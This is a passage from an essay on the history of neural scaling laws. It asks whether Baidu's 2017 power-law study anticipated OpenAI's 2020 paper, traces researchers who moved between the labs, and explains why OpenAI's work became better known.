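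That weakens Baidu's advice to compare designs on small datasets. A small test would have shown the transformer's advantage but greatly understated how large it becomes with scale, and it could miss a design that helps only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little or even hurt in small training runs.

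Hestness and colleagues suspected that steeper curves would require changes to the data, and suggested studying methods such as data filtering. Later work gives this idea some support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sorscher and colleagues, which found that error could fall exponentially when researchers kept the right examples. Patel and Han trained small models with the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. But they didn't measure exponents, so the gain from data could be another downward shift of the curve rather than a steeper slope.

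*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A steeper exponent could cause such a change, but so could a sudden increase in compute or a design that lowers the whole curve. The record plots loss against release date, so it does not show which of these happened. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed improvements arrived together.

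### Is there a theory of the exponents?

Hestness and colleagues called for a "redoubled effort" to explain their exponents. Just over two years later, Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. They compared the laws to thermodynamics as it stood before physicists derived it from the motion of particles.

Theorists have since proposed several mechanisms, many of which trace the exponent to properties of the data. That agrees with Baidu's guess that the exponent depends on the problem domain. But *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the basic reason cross-entropy follows a power law as unclear. Explanations that work for simpler measures of error, such as the squared distance from the right answer, are hard to extend to cross-entropy.

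### How good were the 2019 projections?

In a 2019 follow-up, three members of the Baidu team projected that word models would reach a loss of 2.48 per word with 100 times the data and a suitably larger network. Developers had that much text by 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 200 billion words, compared with the billion-word corpus behind Baidu's curves.

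A rough conversion suggests that the target loss was also achievable. At 1.4 tokens per word, a loss of 2.48 per word is about 1.77 per token, which Kaplan and colleagues' compute law predicts at about the amount of compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. This only weakly supports the projection, because the two teams used different text. Baidu's corpus consisted of shuffled sentences, so its networks could not use earlier sentences to predict the next word, and they only had to choose among 10,000 words.

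The projected balance between model size and data poorly predicted what developers did next. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters and trained mostly on a collection of web pages. Patel and Han put the public counterpart of that collection at about 9 billion tokens. GPT-3 had about 117 times the parameters and 33 times the data. For that increase in data, Baidu's exponent for word models implies a network only 11 times as large.

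## Was the paper overlooked, and who was given the credit?

Researchers who worked on scaling knew about the Baidu paper. OpenAI cited it in 2020 and again in 2023, when it described how it had trained GPT-4. But most accounts of scaling laws start with OpenAI's 2020 paper, so some writers have called the Baidu paper forgotten. Few people outside the field had heard of it until late 2024, and many who have written about it since then misstate what it found.

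### Early notice

Baidu announced the study, and The Morning Paper, a blog that summarised computer science research, covered it in March 2018. The nine researchers had posted it online as a preprint. In 2023 OpenAI still listed both it and OpenAI's own 2020 paper as preprints, so publication in a journal or at a conference can't explain why OpenAI's paper became more famous.

Specialists continued to discuss the paper. Viering and Loog criticised its curve fitting in their 2021 review, Caballero and colleagues credited it in 2022 with extending the power law over many orders of magnitude, and Li and colleagues included it in their 2025 survey. Weng begins her 2026 history with a section on early efforts to predict a model's loss, before turning to OpenAI's work.

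Some researchers call scaling laws well established and cite only Rosenfeld, Kaplan and Hoffmann, leaving out the Baidu paper. Others cite the Baidu team for the idea of reducible loss, the part of the loss that more data or a larger model can still remove. This is odd, because the team described an irreducible region but drew most of its trend lines without subtracting the irreducible loss.

### How OpenAI described the paper

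Kaplan and colleagues clearly acknowledge the 2017 paper and its 2019 follow-up, describing them as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". This acknowledgement comes after all their results, so anyone who read only the introduction would have missed it.

The passage is less clear about what Baidu had found. For power laws between performance and the amount of data, Kaplan and colleagues cite two works from 2001, one of them by Banko and Brill. They credit the Baidu team with studying how model size and data size scale together, which was the team's second result, but don't mention that it had measured falling error in four domains. In their closing discussion, they write that it would be interesting to test their laws on images, audio and video, and that they don't know which results depend on language. Baidu had already tested the effect of data on images and speech, though not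 the effect of compute.

OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares its results with Baidu's only to note a disagreement. Baidu found that data has to grow faster than the network, whereas OpenAI found that it can grow more slowly. With Baidu's exponent for word models, a network twice as large is the best fit for about 2.7 times as much data. With OpenAI's exponent, it needs only about 1.7 times as much. But these are different quantities, so both figures could be right.

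Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge Rosenfeld's team, writing in a footnote that its paper made similar predictions and appeared after they had completed their own work.

In 2023 OpenAI gave the Baidu team credit for something it had not done. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers predicted the model's final loss from smaller runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute. They fitted the formula

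loss = a·C^b + c

where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss. Cortes and colleagues had used the same form in 1993, with data in place of compute. The prediction was very accurate. To support the use of power laws in compute, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites five papers, with Baidu's first and Kaplan's fourth. The order may mean nothing, as it follows neither date nor alphabet. But the Baidu team never plotted error against compute, so it is an unlikely source for that claim.

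### The people who worked at both companies

Several researchers moved from Baidu to the American laboratories that later built large language models. The list below draws on Baidu's and OpenAI's papers and the references in the GPT-4 report.

| Researcher | Work at Baidu | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Deep Speech 2 (2015) | OpenAI's scaling-law paper (January 2020) |
| Heewoo Jun | The 2017 paper | OpenAI's extension of scaling laws to images, video and mathematics (later in 2020) |
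| Sharan Narang | The 2017 paper | Google's language models T5 (2019) and PaLM (2022) |
| Yanqi Zhou | The 2017 paper | T5 (2019) |

Amodei matters most of these to the question of credit. According to *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's fiercest former employee"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Gregory Diamos saw code that Amodei had written at Stanford and urged Baidu to hire him. Amodei joined in 2014 and worked on speech recognition. The Deep Speech 2 paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so his name comes first and other researchers cite it as "Amodei et al."

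He later traced his interest in scaling to this period. In a November podcast, he said that his first project at Baidu, in late 2014, was speech recognition with Andrew Ng, then the company's chief scientist. He noticed that the models improved when he gave them more data, made them larger or trained them for longer. His account appears in Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a South China Morning Post article.

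Noticing that larger models and more data help falls well short of a scaling law, which gives the rate of improvement and lets researchers forecast the result of a larger run. 虎嗅网 makes the stronger claim that accuracy rose along a smooth, stable curve as the team increased model size, data and compute together. The published curve for Deep Speech 2 does not show this, because the network stayed the same size throughout.

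Secondary accounts also disagree about when Amodei became convinced. According to Frontier Voices' *Scaling Laws*, a web page that summarises the views of AI leaders, his belief dates from 2019, when GPT-2 provided the first real evidence. On that page he compares scaling to a chemical reaction with data, compute and model size as the ingredients. 虎嗅网 links the same comparison to his experiments at Baidu. Both accounts could be right if he saw a pattern in speech in 2014 and trusted it as a general rule only after GPT-2. But his recollections are weak evidence of what he believed at the time, because he gave them a decade later, after the idea had made him famous.

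Amodei left Baidu at the end of 2015, two years before the scaling paper, and is not one of its nine authors. Anything he took from Baidu to OpenAI came from the earlier speech work. The 2017 team also drew on that work, and Diamos co-wrote both the speech and scaling papers. The Baidu and OpenAI scaling studies may therefore both have grown out of the speech project, so neither was necessarily based on the other.

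How much Amodei contributed to the OpenAI study is uncertain. According to the paper's note on contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research and Amodei provided "guidance throughout the project". Jun is a less likely link, because his name appears in neither the author list nor the acknowledgements of the January 2020 paper.

Kaplan and colleagues had read Baidu's 2017 paper and cited it, so OpenAI did not have to learn about the result from former Baidu employees. The citation doesn't show whether the result prompted the OpenAI project or whether the team found it later while reviewing earlier work.

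### The credit debate since 2024

The Baidu paper reached a wide audience in November 2024, amid reports that larger models had begun to bring smaller gains. In a TIME article on whether AI progress was slowing down, Booth (2024) wrote that Baidu's researchers had shown in 2017 that more data and computing power bring predictable improvements in images, speech and language. Booth added that OpenAI, "noticing the same trend", coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020.

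Baidu measured the effect of data but not of computing power. OpenAI added the laws for network size and compute, and a rule for allocating compute. Saying that OpenAI contributed only the name "scaling laws" therefore gives Baidu too much credit and OpenAI too little. OpenAI also did not coin the name, which Müller and colleagues had used for learning curves in the 1990s.

Amodei's podcast interview came out in the same month, and people in AI then discussed whether Baidu had been first. The South China Morning Post ran the question as a headline. Baidu was just over two years ahead of OpenAI on how data affects the error of deep networks in several domains, and nothing in OpenAI's paper contradicts this. Baidu was not first on the effect of compute. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had fitted a power law to a neural network's learning curve, and used it to forecast a larger run,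 more than twenty years before either company.

A later wave of articles in China focused on Amodei. 虎嗅网 published one in November 2026, the day after Anthropic, the company he co-founded, began trading on the stock market. The article dwells on the irony that the head of a company that blocks Chinese users began his career in industry at Baidu. It traces the beginnings of scaling laws to Baidu's laboratory but never mentions the 2017 paper. It describes Diamos only as the man who discovered Amodei and leaves out the other eight authors.

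### Was it a Chinese discovery?

The question matters politically because US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China rest on the assumption that better AI needs more computing power, as Booth points out. If a Chinese company was the first to show how reliably AI improves with scale, the story of American leadership in large models is less simple.

Baidu invested early and ambitiously in deep learning. According to 成 (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, Baidu tried to buy the company that Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two of his students, including the future OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Baidu and Google bid the price up to 44 million dollars before Hinton chose Google. Baidu also paid for the large experiments behind the 2017 study.

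The laboratory where Amodei worked was in Sunnyvale, California. Ng, a Stanford professor, ran it, and Diamos had joined from the American chipmaker Nvidia. 成 describes the lab as a rival of Baidu's engineers in Beijing, whose speech system narrowly beat the Californian one in an internal test. The 2017 paper lists all nine authors under "Baidu Research" without giving a location. A Chinese company did publish the result first, but it is misleading to present the work as research done in China.

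Not all Chinese writers credit Baidu with the idea. When 新智元 reported in July 2026 on the error in OpenAI's allocation rule, it called OpenAI's 2020 paper the original scaling law, as the DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman had done. Two years earlier, an American magazine had given Baidu more credit.

### Why OpenAI's paper became better known

GPT-3 probably mattered more than anything in the text of either paper. OpenAI released it within months of the scaling-law paper, and the two shared several authors, including Kaplan and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Anyone could then see what a much larger model could do. Baidu's paper had no comparable demonstration, and its 2019 follow-up contained only projections.

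The compute law was a second advantage, and the GPT-4 report is good evidence of its practical value. In it, OpenAI's researchers explain that they could not feasibly tune a model of that size by trial and error, so they needed to predict its behaviour from small runs. Baidu's method still needed a search at the largest scale. A developer with a fixed budget and plenty of text could do more with OpenAI's formulas, even though the allocation rule turned out to be wrong.

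The timing of the transformer may also have hurt the paper's reception. Google researchers introduced it in June 2017, six months before the Baidu paper, whose language and speech results all came from recurrent networks. By 2020 readers could reasonably wonder whether those results still applied. The evidence for this explanation is only circumstantial, and the explanation does not cover the paper's image results, which came from a different kind of network.

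There is less evidence that Baidu's paper suffered because its title lacked the word "law". Its abstract uses "power-law" three times, so the claim was hard to miss. A short name is convenient for journalists, and TIME and 虎嗅网 both credit OpenAI with naming scaling laws. But both were writing after the term had become famous, so their articles can't show that the name caused the fame.

Some people blame Baidu for not building on the work. Jun, Narang and Zhou all left the company, and Ng had left in March 2017, nine months before the paper appeared. Their departures fit that explanation but don't show what Baidu did with the result. People who had worked on the research helped build large language models elsewhere, so the knowledge was not lost even if the paper received little attention.

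The field may also have been unready for the message. According to Forethought, most AI researchers before the 2020s expected progress to come from new architectures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that others considered his company's faith in scaling "heretical", though he has an obvious interest in telling the story that way. Hestness and colleagues challenged the prevailing view less directly than they could have. They complained that better architectures often depend on "unreliable epiphany", but offered larger datasets and more computation only as a "lower-risk complement" to the search for them. Kaplan and colleagues were bolder, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". OpenAI's paper faced the same sceptical audience in January 2020, so the field's attitude can explain why Baidu's result made little impression at first, but not why the gap between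 the two papers persisted.

The paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues is a rough test of these explanations. It came out before OpenAI's, and DeepMind later used a similar formula, yet neither TIME nor 虎嗅网 mentions it. Baidu's management and nationality can't explain its relative obscurity. Like the Baidu paper, it gave no rule for allocating a compute budget, and no famous model followed it, so those two explanations are more plausible than the ones that apply only to Baidu.
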